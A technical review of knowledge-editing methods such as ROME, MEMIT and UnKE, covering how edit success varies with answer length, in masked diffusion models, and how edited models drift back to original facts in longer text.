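A small set of scores can show whether the model produced the new answer, whether it did so for the right reason, and whether it avoided contradicting that answer afterwards. No single score can show all three, and using several adds little work.

- Report the share of answers with every token correct, on the edit prompt, on paraphrases and after a short instruction. Teacher forcing gives this figure in one pass if the researcher counts only complete answers. Separate the results by the number of tokens in the answer.
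- Search the first 20 tokens or so of free generation for the new answer and its aliases, matching whole words. Search the same text for the original answer.
- Let the model finish its answer, and ask the judge two separate questions: whether the first answer is correct, and whether the rest repeats it, leaves the subject or contradicts it. Have people check a sample of the verdicts.
- Give the same scores for the unedited model. Include questions that it can already answer, to show how often it runs on without an edit.
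- State the exact prompt, the stop tokens, the length limit, the judge and its instructions.
- If the share of correct tokens appears at all, for comparison with older papers, print the unedited model's share next to it.

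## How success changes with the length of the answer

Under strict scoring, edits did worse on QAEdit than on CounterFact, but the two datasets differ in far more than the length of their answers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, isolated the effect of length by testing MEMIT on answers of one to four tokens under the same scoring rule. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which write from left to right, success fell by at most 3.5 points with each extra token. In LLaDA and Dream, which fill in blanks in any order, most four-token edits failed.

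### Facts from KAMEL

CounterFact has too few long answers for this comparison, so Park and Jo used KAMEL, a dataset that Kalo and Fichtel (2022) introduced to test language models' factual knowledge. An older test, LAMA, accepted only answers that were single tokens in the vocabularies of several models. Such answers are usually frequent words, and for most of LAMA's geographical relations they are countries or large cities. KAMEL allows answers of any length, including the names of small villages, and its answers average 4.86 tokens. In 2022, language models' best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. Many of KAMEL's facts concern obscure subjects, so an edit may have little stored knowledge to overcome.

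Park and Jo turned the facts into edits in five steps:

1. They kept the facts with a single correct answer, which cover 54 relations.
2. They assigned a fact to a length only if its answer had that number of tokens in both of the models they were comparing.
3. As the new answer, they took the answer to another fact with the same relation and the same number of tokens.
4. They wrote one paraphrase for each relation, because KAMEL has only one prompt per relation.
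5. They drew 200 facts at each length.

The one-token facts come from only 18 relations, because one-token answers occur mostly in a few kinds of fact, such as those about countries. The longer facts come from 34 or 35 relations, so the groups differ in subject matter as well as answer length.

MEMIT ran with EasyEdit's settings on four consecutive layers, which Park and Jo chose for each model by testing edits on CounterFact. If that choice favours answers of any particular length, it favours one-token answers.

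As in their CounterFact tests, Park and Jo cut the generated text to answer length and searched it for the new answer. The old and new answers have the same length here, so the new answer has to fill nearly the whole output. But the search ignores case and word boundaries, so "Somalia" would count as a success for "Mali". False matches like this are more likely with short answers and would make the decline with length look slightly larger than it is.

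### Small losses in left-to-right models

The table gives the efficacy of MEMIT in the two left-to-right models. The last column gives the efficacy it would have in Llama if every token had the same chance of being right, independently of the others.

| Tokens in the answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama, if token errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
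| 3 | 0.965 | 0.915 | 0.927 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.885 | 0.904 |

Llama failed on 5 of the 200 one-token answers and 23 of the 200 four-token answers. Qwen failed on none of the one-token answers and 10 of the four-token answers. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large, so the decline in success with longer answers is probably real.

If errors are independent, the predicted success rate is qᴺ, where q is the success rate for one token and N is the number of tokens. At four tokens, Llama's score is 1.9 percentage points below the prediction, which is less than the score's standard error (2.3 points). The prediction is even less certain, because five failures in 200 are compatible with a true q from about 0.94 to 0.99, which gives predictions from 0.79 to 0.97. Rounding q from 0.975 to 0.98 raises the prediction to 0.92 and nearly doubles the gap. Qwen's scores fit the same pattern,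 since its 200 successes at one token are compatible with a q of 0.985, which would give 0.94 at four tokens.

Given these results, MEMIT is unlikely to fail as soon as an answer has more than one token. The vector seems to work about as well for each token of a four-token name as for a single token.

A drop in success as answers get longer does not show that the tokens fail independently. Liu and colleagues found that an unedited model often has a high loss on the first token of an answer and a low loss on the rest. Most failures may therefore occur at the first token, and longer answers may fail more often only because they contain rarer names, which would produce much the same curve. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording the position of the first wrong token in each failed answer.

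Park and Jo repeated the test with older models, using a separate set of facts for each pair of models. Llama-2-7B scored 0.92, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.79 for answers of one, two, three and four tokens. If every token had the same success rate as a one-token answer and errors were independent, the four-token score would have been 0.72. The later tokens may therefore have been easier than the first, although sampling error could also explain the difference. GPT-2-medium, with 355 million parameters, scored 0.90 at two tokens, and its score fell by 0.18 from one token to four.

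Success therefore falls by 0.05 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.09 in Llama-3-8B, 0.13 in Llama-2-7B and 0.18 in GPT-2-medium as answers lengthen from one token to four. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but success fell more in the older ones. Much of the evidence for ROME and MEMIT comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are also older, so success on longer answers may fall more in those models than in Llama 3 or Qwen.

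### Models that fill in blanks

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, called mask tokens, and predicts all of them at once. It fills in the position it is most confident about, predicts the others again with that token in place, and repeats this until no blanks are left. Unlike a left-to-right model, it can use the text on both sides of a blank.

Park and Jo compared two such models with left-to-right models of the same size and depth. They paired LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch, with Llama-3-8B. They paired Dream, whose training started from the weights of Qwen2.5, with Qwen2.5-7B. Both models in each pair received the same edits.

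With one-token answers, the blank-filling models did nearly as well as the others. As the answers grew longer, LLaDA's efficacy fell from 0.92 to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.27. Dream's fell from 0.97 at one token to 0.34 at four (0.38 in the first version of the paper, which edited slightly different layers).

Park and Jo attribute the decline to a mismatch between fitting and generation, which the edit from "FC Barcelona" to "Inter Miami" illustrates.

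1. MEMIT fits the vector on "Lionel Messi plays for" followed by two blanks. It adjusts the vector until the model predicts "Inter" in the first blank and "Miami" in the second.
2. Generation starts from the same input. Suppose the model is more confident about the second blank and fills in "Miami".
3. The model now has to predict the first blank with "Miami" already in place. MEMIT never fitted the vector on this input, so the model may prefer some other token there.
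4. The model keeps whatever it writes, and in a longer answer a wrong token also affects the remaining blanks.

An answer of N tokens can produce 2ᴺ − 1 different inputs with at least one blank, or 15 for a four-token answer. The model passes through four of these 15 while writing the answer, but MEMIT fits the vector only on the one where all four positions are blank. For a one-token answer, the only input is the fully blank one, so the mismatch does not affect it.

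The filled-in tokens also change the model's internal state at "Messi", because information can flow backwards from the answer to the subject. The input to the edited layer may then differ from the key vector that MEMIT used, and the layer would return a somewhat different value. In a left-to-right model, the answer comes after the subject and cannot affect the state there.

Park and Jo tested their explanation by giving the edited model a correct token of the new answer. This could weaken the edit, even though knowing part of a name should ordinarily make the rest easier to guess. A longer output reduced the edit's success much less than a longer answer did. When LLaDA had 8 to 32 blanks to fill after CounterFact edits, efficacy was between 0.82 and 0.86, compared with 0.91 when the number of blanks matched the answer.

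Many failed outputs contain part of the new answer. In one case the new answer was "trance", which LLaDA's tokenizer splits into "tr" and "ance". One output was "trit", with only the first token right, and another was "dance", with only the second. To see how common this is, Park and Jo counted how many of the new answer's tokens appeared anywhere in the output.

| Tokens in the answer | Answer tokens that appear | Complete answers | Answer tokens that appear in failed outputs |
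|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5% | 59.5% | 35% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 32.5% | 32% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 26.5% | 33% |

The gap between the second and third columns grows from 14 to 24 points as answers get longer. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that a failed output contains about a third of the new answer's tokens at every length. This suggests that the gap grows simply because more outputs fail, whereas Park and Jo read it as a sign that LLaDA has the right tokens but increasingly fails to combine them.

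### Fitting the partly filled answers

If the mismatch causes the failures, fitting the vector on partly filled answers should reduce them. Park and Jo changed the search for the vector accordingly. At each step they choose at random how many tokens to reveal, from none to N − 1, and which ones. They then adjust the vector to improve the predictions for the remaining blanks. If S is the set of revealed positions and t_S the tokens in them, the answer part of the loss becomes

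L(δ) = E_S [ −Σ log P(tᵢ | p, t_S) ],

where the sum covers the positions i that are still blank, E_S is the average over random choices of S, and P gives the model's probabilities with the change δ in place. The original search always leaves S empty. MEMIT's formula for the weight update stays the same.

The new search has more inputs to cover, so Park and Jo gave it four times as many steps for LLaDA. They also ran the original search with the increased number of steps, which separates the effect of the revealed tokens from that of the extra computation.

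| Tokens in the answer | Original search | Original search, more steps | Search with revealed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

For four-token answers, efficacy rises by 46 points, of which 12 come from the extra steps and 34 from revealing tokens. The usual number of steps was therefore too small for long answers in LLaDA. It is not known whether more steps would also help Llama or Qwen.

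On paraphrases, the correction raised LLaDA's success from 0.36 to 0.52 at two tokens and from 0.14 to 0.36 at four. With two-token answers, fine-tuning LLaDA with a limit on the weight changes matched MEMIT's uncorrected efficacy of 0.60 but reached only 0.21 on paraphrases.

Efficacy also depends on the order in which the search reveals the tokens. With three-token answers, LLaDA's efficacy was 0.59 when the search revealed them from left to right, 0.62 when it started with the positions the unedited model was most confident about, and 0.76 when it chose them at random. Revealing from left to right reproduces teacher forcing, which suits a model that generates text in that order but covers only some of the inputs LLaDA receives.

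The weak result for the confidence order is harder to explain, because LLaDA first fills in the position where its confidence is highest. The edit may change which position that is, which would make the unedited model's order a poor guide to the edited model's. Training on many different combinations seems to work better than predicting the order.

For Dream, the size of the correction's effect is less clear. In the first version of the paper, the correction raised Dream's efficacy at three tokens only from 0.46 to 0.59. In the current version, the corrected score is 0.90, but Park and Jo also doubled the number of steps, loosened the limit on the size of δ and moved the edit up one layer. The looser limit may account for part of the gain, since a tight one can prevent the search from finding a suitable vector.

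The correction also helped three other blank-filling models. For four-token answers, efficacy rose from 0.27 to 0.75 in LLaDA-1.5, from 0.52 to 0.71 in DiffuLLaMA and from 0.13 to 0.37 in the much smaller DiffuGPT-m. DiffuLLaMA started from the weights of Llama 2, so the problem can appear when developers retrain a left-to-right model to fill in blanks.

MEMIT works better on left-to-right models because teacher forcing fits the vector on every input the model receives while generating the correct answer. Anyone who adapts an editing method to a model that generates text differently has to check which inputs that model receives during generation.

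### Where the length results may not hold

The losses for Llama and Qwen are small, but they come from one method and one kind of test, and the result can change a lot with different facts. In another experiment, Park and Jo made 100 single edits from the part of RippleEdits about well-known subjects, where most names have several tokens. RippleEdits checks that the model gives the new answer before testing the effects of an edit. MEMIT passed this check for 99% of the edits in Qwen but only 44% in Llama.

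Length alone cannot explain Llama's result, because the two models received the same edits and their tokenizers split names in similar ways. Facts about famous subjects may be harder to change in Llama, or its MEMIT settings may be poorly suited to these facts. Park and Jo do not determine which explanation is right. A score of 0.89 on four-token answers from KAMEL does not mean that the same edit would work 89% of the time on a famous person.

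Other studies give only partial evidence on length. *KLOD* separately reports results for answers of several tokens, which make up 77.1% of its zsRE edits. More than 99.5% of these edits had every token right under teacher forcing, so free generation from the same prompt would also give the complete answer. However, this figure covers only KLOD's own training method and combines all lengths above one token. *AnyEdit* (2025) plots success against length for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but the sharp drop it reports comes only after 30 tokens, far beyond the length of most names.

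There appears to be no comparable breakdown for short answers with ROME, but it searches for its vector in nearly the same way as MEMIT, so similar losses are plausible for single edits. There also seems to be no breakdown by length for long sequences of edits or for models much larger than 8 billion parameters. Length could matter more in long sequences than in single edits, because if each new edit slightly disturbs the earlier ones, a four-token answer has four tokens that could go wrong.

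The length results for Llama and Qwen don't cover paraphrases, only the edit prompt, where the fit is strongest. KAMEL also has just one prompt per relation, so it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the length of the answer or from awkward wording in the prompt.

The new answers were all real names that also occur as answers elsewhere in KAMEL, so the models had probably seen most of them in training. An invented name of four tokens could be harder to edit in. Because the output is cut off at the length of the answer, an edit counts as a success if the model writes "Inter Miami", even if it would have gone on to say that Messi plays in Barcelona.

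## Answers that begin with the new fact and return to the old one

A hybrid answer begins with the new answer, or part of it, and continues with the original fact. For example, after an edit that moves Messi from Barcelona to Inter Miami, a model might write that he plays for Inter Miami and, a sentence later, that his home stadium is in Barcelona. Short tests rarely detect hybrids because they check too little of the output. Yang and colleagues found that ROME's score halved when the model kept writing after the answer, but they did not separate contradictions from repetition.

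### Three kinds of hybrid

An answer can return to the old fact as early as partway through a name. Suppose an invented edit moves a company's headquarters from "South Dakota" to "North Carolina". The edited model gives "North" a probability of 0.9 and, after it, "Dakota" 0.6 and "Carolina" 0.3. It gives "South" 0.05 and, after it, "Dakota" 0.9. The new answer has a total probability of 0.27 and the original 0.045, so the edit easily passes CounterFact's comparison. It also passes a first-token test. But a model that always picks the most probable token will write "North Dakota", which combines part of each name.

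In other hybrids, the new answer is complete but a detail of the original fact follows it, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, France" (also invented). Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, report a real case in which Llama-2-7b-chat placed the Dawa River in Malta and then described it as a tributary of the Jubba in Somalia. The model had received the new fact in its prompt, with no change to its weights, so this kind of hybrid is not limited to ROME and MEMIT.

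The model may also restate the original fact in a later sentence. After a MEMIT edit, the same model attributed the iPod Touch to Nintendo, then wrote in the next sentence that Apple had developed the iPod.

An old detail is an error only if it contradicts the new answer. Gustave Eiffel's company could still have built a tower in Rome, but that tower could not be in France. Some continuations are consistent with the new answer. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model's continuation connected the island with Loch Lomond, which is in Scotland.

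| Score | "North Dakota" | "in Rome, France" | "in Rome", later "in Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Probability of new against original answer | Can miss it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Exact match, cut to answer length | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Search of a longer text for the original answer | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Judge reading the complete output | Catches it | Depends on instructions | Depends on instructions |

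Splices are probably uncommon on the edit prompt in recent left-to-right models. In the KAMEL tests by Park and Jo, MEMIT failed on 11.5% of four-token answers in Llama-3-8B and 5% in Qwen2.5-7B, and splices can be at most that common. In LLaDA, 60% to 74% of the failed outputs contained part of the new answer, but these counts include other wrong endings as well as splices. Failure rates don't limit how common the two kinds of hybrid with a complete new answer are, because a test that cuts the output to the answer's length counts them as successes.

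### Why the original fact comes back

The loss used to find the value vector stops at the answer's last token, so a vector that leads the model from "Inter Miami" to Florida can have the same loss as one that leads it back to Barcelona. This follows from the equation, but it explains only why a return is possible, not where the original fact comes from.

Researchers could measure how much the missing loss matters by fitting the same edits with and without a consistent sentence after the answer, then comparing the continuations. Nobody appears to have done this for short answers. *EtCon* provides indirect evidence. Its second stage applies reinforcement learning after the edit, which greatly improved several editors' success but did little for unedited models. This training changes much more than the text after the answer, so the result does not isolate the effect of the missing loss. Fitting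 a longer text may also create a new problem, since *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models recall later parts of such a text poorly when the earlier parts are missing from the prompt.

There is better evidence that the original fact survives elsewhere in the model. ROME changes a layer's output for one key, and prompts that elicit the fact in another way may not use that key. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such cases, mostly in GPT-2. After an edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the model wrote "English" when the prompt named her but still wrote "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films. After another edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome or Paris depending on the prompt. These single examples show that the original fact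 can survive, but not how often it does.

ROME's objective even protects some old details. Its KL term penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a", where "French" is a likely next word. An edit to her mother tongue therefore conflicts with this term, which helps keep the model describing her as a French actress.

The old and new facts can also coexist after other kinds of update. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that after continued fine-tuning, a model could write the new answer but still accept both the old and new answers as correct when asked to verify each one.

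A third possible cause is the model's tendency to continue the words it has just written in familiar ways. After "North", "Dakota" is a familiar continuation regardless of the answer the edit was meant to install. This could produce splices, but the evidence is weak. The same tendency helps the edit whenever the new answer is the most familiar continuation of its first token. It should also make a return to the original answer less likely once the new one is complete, because "Rome" makes "Italy" more likely than "France". In the LessWrong post's counts, GPT-2 mentioned Rome after the Eiffel Tower edit more often than it had mentioned Paris before, although edits to other places gave less clear results.

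### Inside a model that reverts

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, examined what happens in the layers when the original answer returns. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the original after some added text. They put one of three prefixes before the prompt:

- a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, such as three sentences on Toronto before a prompt about a television network that the edit had moved from Toronto to London;
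- the original answer repeated, such as "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by";
- a question containing the original fact, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct then wrote the original answer on the CounterFact prompts. Without the prefix, all three editors had 100% efficacy.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
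|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues kept a prompt only if it had already brought back the original answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these percentages do not measure how often prefixes undo edits in general. ROME's 55%, for example, is its failure rate on prompts that had already caused at least one of those methods to fail. The paper reports how many prompts passed this filter (1,011 from CounterFact and 469 from zsRE) but not how many were tested, so readers cannot calculate the general rate.

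To find where the answer returns to the old fact, they ran each edited model on the prompt with and without a prefix. They then copied one token's hidden state at one layer from the run with the prefix into the run without it, and measured the probabilities of both answers.

At the last token of the subject, states copied from the earlier layers lowered the probability of the new answer. Xie and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into token probabilities as if it were the output of the last layer. With the prefix, the new answer was weaker in roughly layers 5 to 15, but the original answer still ranked below it. The prefix therefore seems to weaken the edit at the subject without restoring the old fact there.

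The original answer overtook the new one at the last token of the prompt, where states copied from the later layers made the original more probable. Xie and colleagues call this the reversal of the residual stream. The MLPs in these layers lowered the original's probability, while some of the attention layers raised it, including layer 27 of Llama's 32, counting from zero. When the researchers set the output of such attention layers to zero, the original no longer overtook the new answer.

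Each attention layer has several heads that read the text separately. After ROME edits to Llama, six heads in layers 23 to 31 carried most of the signal for the original answer, and five of them reappeared after MEMIT edits. Xie and colleagues then switched off every head whose own output gave the original answer a probability above 0.1.

| Model and editor | Original answer, before → after | New answer, before → after |
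|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |

The heads clearly contribute to the return, but even without them the original answer stays ahead of the new one on average, including in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The new answer gains only part of the probability that the original loses. That share ranges from 14% after MEMIT edits to Llama to 55% after MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

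The heads' role is less certain. Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads hold the original knowledge, but all three prefixes name the original answer, so the heads may simply copy it from the text. If a prefix about an unrelated city made the heads promote that city just as strongly, copying would be the more likely explanation. Their test on unlearning, where training makes a model withhold a fact, is some evidence against pure copying. They brought the facts back with optimised strings, which do not have to contain the answer, and late heads still contributed. However, that test used a different, smaller model and only 50 samples, and the heads' signal for the original answer was much weaker.

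### From built prompts to ordinary text

Xie and colleagues' percentages cannot be used as rates for hybrids. Their prompts contain the original answer, and the model goes wrong at the first answer token, whereas in a hybrid the text before the return contains the new answer. Their results are more relevant once a model has returned to the original answer. If it writes "Paris" once in a text about the Eiffel Tower, everything after that has the original answer in its context, much as in the attack prompts. One wrong detail could therefore lead the model to restate the original fact in full.

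Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested contexts closer to ordinary text. They removed the original answer from the subject's Wikipedia profile and put the profile before the prompt. The table gives their results for single CounterFact edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Prompt | ROME: new answer | ROME: original returns | MEMIT: new answer | MEMIT: original returns |
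|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, no context | 74.7% | 2.2% | 78.2% | 2.0% |
| Edit prompt after the profile | 55.7% | 26.3% | 81.2% | 14.5% |
| Same, with a pronoun for the subject | 21.3% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 27.3% |
| User doubts the answer | 16.9% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 33.9% |

In the second and third rows, the model cannot be copying the original answer, because the profile no longer contains it. Other details in the profile may still point to that answer, such as a French birthplace in an article about an actress whose language the edit has changed. The pronoun row matters most for hybrids, because a text that has introduced its subject usually continues with "she" or "it". Attention can still reach the edited state at the name, but the original answer returns more often than when the prompt repeats the name. The last row is weaker evidence about weight editing, because an editor that only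 puts the new fact in the prompt reverted in 49.3% of cases when the user raised doubts, more often than ROME or MEMIT.

Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 chat with Llama-2-7B-chat after 50 successful MEMIT edits. GPT-4 steered each conversation towards related facts without giving away the new answer. In 38% of the conversations, the model first gave the new answer, then denied it and returned to the original. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. For example, after an edit that made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a reminder that Dawkins is a biologist was enough to confuse the model. The 38% is the closest figure here to a rate at which models later return to the old fact. But with 50 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, and few users would probe a fact so persistently.

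*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduced a milder test, CHED, which adds a sentence before CounterFact prompts, and found that editors that score well without the sentence often fail with it. *SUIT* (2025) breaks down the CHED results by the subject of that sentence. MEMIT scored 75.4 after a sentence about the edited subject and 73.6 after one about the original answer, while AlphaEdit scored 92.7 and 88.6. Scores were only about two to four points lower after a mention of the original answer than after a mention of the subject, which suggests that much of the damage in Xie and colleagues' table comes from how they selected their prompts.

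### Essays after an edit

Rosati and colleagues had edited models write whole articles, and their study remains the most detailed one on the longer text that models write after short factual edits. They used two prompts for each edit. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they requested one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where it actually stands. Both prompts listed properties that the article should cover.

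The researchers had graduate students rate 72 passages on nine questions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then trained a language model on ratings by GPT-4 and the students, and used it to rate articles after 300 edits. The table gives its mean ratings for Llama-2-7b-chat.

| Statement about the articles | No edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main article treats the new fact as true | 2.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
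| Most old facts still hold in the main article | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| The main article does not contradict itself | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| The two articles do not contradict each other | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

In GPT-J, the edits hardly showed in the articles. The first rating rose from 1.3 without an edit to only 2.8 with ROME and 2.1 with MEMIT.

The second row shows what Rosati and colleagues call factual drift, the loss of true statements about the subject other than the edited one. Results from a separate classifier, which labeled articles as supporting or contradicting a given statement, confirmed that ROME and MEMIT caused more drift than the other editors. For example, after MEMIT changed the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, GPT-J also described her teacher as Polish. In such cases the model extends the new fact too far, which is the opposite of returning to the old one.

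The drift score can also reward answers that mix the new fact with the old one. The instructions to the raters include an article that places the Eiffel Tower in "Rome, Italy" and mark it as inconsistent with the old fact that the tower is in France, so an article with "Rome, France" would do better on that question. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that some drift may be desirable when the new fact implies other changes.

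The rows on contradiction come closer to measuring hybrids, but they are unreliable. The students' agreement about whether a passage contradicted itself was no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). Llama-2-7b-chat also often had no old fact to return to, because before editing it knew the original answer in only 18% of the CounterFact cases.

Scores on short answers predicted little about the articles. The rank correlation between success on the edit prompt and treating the new fact as true was 0.10. Drift and self-contradiction had correlations between −0.08 and 0.05 with all the short tests. Noisy ratings would also weaken these correlations, but raters agreed much more on the question about the new fact, and its correlations were still at most 0.17.

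Rosati and colleagues found the iPod example among the 200 lowest-rated outputs, which they read by hand, so their error analysis gives no rate for hybrids either. Newer work on long texts mostly studies other problems. *DocMEdit* (2025), which has models update whole documents, sorts mistakes into invented content, changes of style, ignored updates and misunderstood facts, and none of these categories is specific to texts that make the change and then undo it. No study appears to have measured how often hybrids occur when an edited model continues writing freely.

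### Finding where the original returns

Researchers could measure this with the tools they already have.

1. Before the edit, have the model write several texts about the subject. Collect the original answer, its aliases and any details that could not be true alongside the new answer, such as "France" and "Seine" for a tower in Rome.
2. After the edit, generate at least 100 tokens from the edit prompt, from paraphrases and from an open request for an article. Do this once with the most probable token at each step and several times with sampling, which can bring up the old name even when it is not the model's first choice.
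3. Search each output for the new answer and for everything on the list. Record the token at which the new answer ends and the token at which the first old item appears. For splices, compare the first few tokens with both names, because a search for either complete name will miss "North Dakota".
4. Have a person read the matches. "The tower used to stand in Paris" mentions the original answer without contradicting the edit.
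5. Give the unedited model the prompt with the new answer already in place and let it continue. If it returns to the original about as often as the edited model does, the edit adds little beyond the words of the answer itself.

Shorter outputs have less text in which to return to the original answer, so it is better to calculate the rate of return for each stretch of text, counting only outputs that reach it without having already returned. Suppose 20 of 200 outputs return within ten tokens of the new answer, and another 60 end at that point without returning. If 12 of the remaining 120 return within the next 40 tokens, the rate is 10% in each stretch. An output that runs for the full 50 tokens then has a 19% chance of returning (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), whereas dividing all 32 returns by 200 gives 16%.

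Where the model returns to the old fact also suggests why it does so. A return partway through the answer's name suggests that the model is continuing the first token the way it usually does. If returns cluster where the text switches from the subject's name to a pronoun or a related subject, the original fact is probably still stored under other keys. Recording the probability of the original answer's first token at every position would show whether it rises gradually or jumps at such a switch.

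## Editing answers of a sentence or more

Some questions need more than a name for an answer. *Everything Is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of what Charles Strachey contributed to British politics and law in the 19th century, which takes a paragraph to explain. To correct such an answer, an editor has to make the model write a new text, often of 100 tokens or more. Researchers call this unstructured knowledge editing, and ROME and MEMIT do badly at it. Newer methods can make a model reproduce one new paragraph almost perfectly, but so can ordinary fine-tuning of a single matrix, and most of these newer methods ruin the model after a few hundred texts.

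### Replacing a triple with a paragraph

In an early test, *AKEW*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave each editor the same new fact in three forms: as a triple, as a paragraph containing the fact, and as all the triples that ChatGPT could extract from that paragraph. They then checked whether the edited model knew the fact. ROME and MEMIT need a subject, a relation and an object, so they could not take the paragraph. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

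| Method | Triple | Paragraph | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 98.7 | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| ROME | 99.6 | – | 16.7 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | – | 16.3 |
| New text in the prompt (IKE) | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 |

On WikiUpdate, a set of real changes with paragraphs from Wikipedia, ROME fell from 99.6% with the triple to 2.3% with the extracted triples.

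Wu and colleagues examined 100 of MEMIT's failures with extracted triples. The extraction was wrong in 22, the model gave the old answer in 19, and it gave an irrelevant answer in the other 59. A likely cause is that many triples from one paragraph share a subject and therefore a key, so MEMIT's least-squares formula can return only a compromise between their values.

*AnyEdit* tested how the format and length of the answer affect MEMIT in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 200 samples of each kind of text. MEMIT did worse on formats such as code and mathematical derivations, to which the unedited model assigned low probability. When the researchers cut the same texts to different lengths, success fell as the texts grew longer. Causal tracing showed that disturbing the input changed the probability of a long answer less than that of a short one.

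*AnyEdit* attributes the decline to an "efficacy barrier", meaning that one edited state cannot control a long answer. Its formula for this barrier is only the success rate written out, so it does not derive any limit from length. Kuratov and colleagues reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, which makes a simple lack of capacity an unlikely cause.

### What overlap scores reward

A paragraph rarely matches its reference word for word, so researchers measure how much the two texts overlap. They commonly use three scores, which papers on editing usually report as percentages.

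- BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in the reference. It penalises outputs that are too short.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.
- BERTScore turns the tokens of both texts into vectors with a language model and measures how similar the best-matching vectors are, so it can give credit for synonyms.

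None of these metrics measures factual accuracy. Suppose the reference is the invented sentence "Anna Berg designed the bridge, which opened in 1931". The same sentence with the wrong year, 1913, matches eight of nine words and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.89. The output "Opened in 1931, the bridge was the work of Anna Berg" is correct but gets only 0.30, because its longest common subsequence with the reference is "opened in 1931". The problem is worse for code, since one wrong symbol may stop a program from running.

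Deng and colleagues introduced UnKEBench, which contains 1,000 false texts, each with a question, a paraphrase of the question and several sub-questions about details. Even an unedited model gets a fair score, because it writes about the right subject in a similar style. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scores 63.2 on BERTScore and 23.7 on ROUGE-L before any edit. A BERTScore of 76 after an edit is therefore a small gain and does not mean that 76% of edits succeeded.

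### One vector at the end of the question

UnKE, Deng and colleagues' method, still fits one vector to the whole answer. It differs from ROME in where it puts that vector and how it writes the vector into the weights.

ROME needs a subject, but a long text may not have a single one. UnKE therefore uses the last token of the question, where the state can draw on the whole question. It then trains a complete layer, attention included, instead of one MLP matrix:

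1. It freezes the model and searches for a change to the last question token's state after layer 7 that makes the upper layers produce the new answer.
2. It records the layer's outputs for a sample of ordinary texts and for the earlier tokens of the question.
3. It trains all the weights of layer 7 by gradient descent until the layer produces the new state itself.

The training in step 3 minimises

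Σ ‖f(sample tokens) − old states‖² + Σ ‖f(earlier question tokens) − old states‖² + ‖f(last question token) − new state‖²,

where f is the output of layer 7. The first two terms protect what the layer did before the edit, and the third installs the answer.

*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) compares UnKE with other editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the original questions in UnKEBench, UnKE reached a ROUGE-L of 93.3, compared with 45.2 for ROME and 29.8 for MEMIT. UnKE uses only one vector, so one vector must be able to encode most of a paragraph. The searches for UnKE's and MEMIT's vectors also used the same number of steps and learning rate. MEMIT's low score therefore probably has more to do with the position of the vector, or with writing it into the weights, than with the number of tokens it has to encode.

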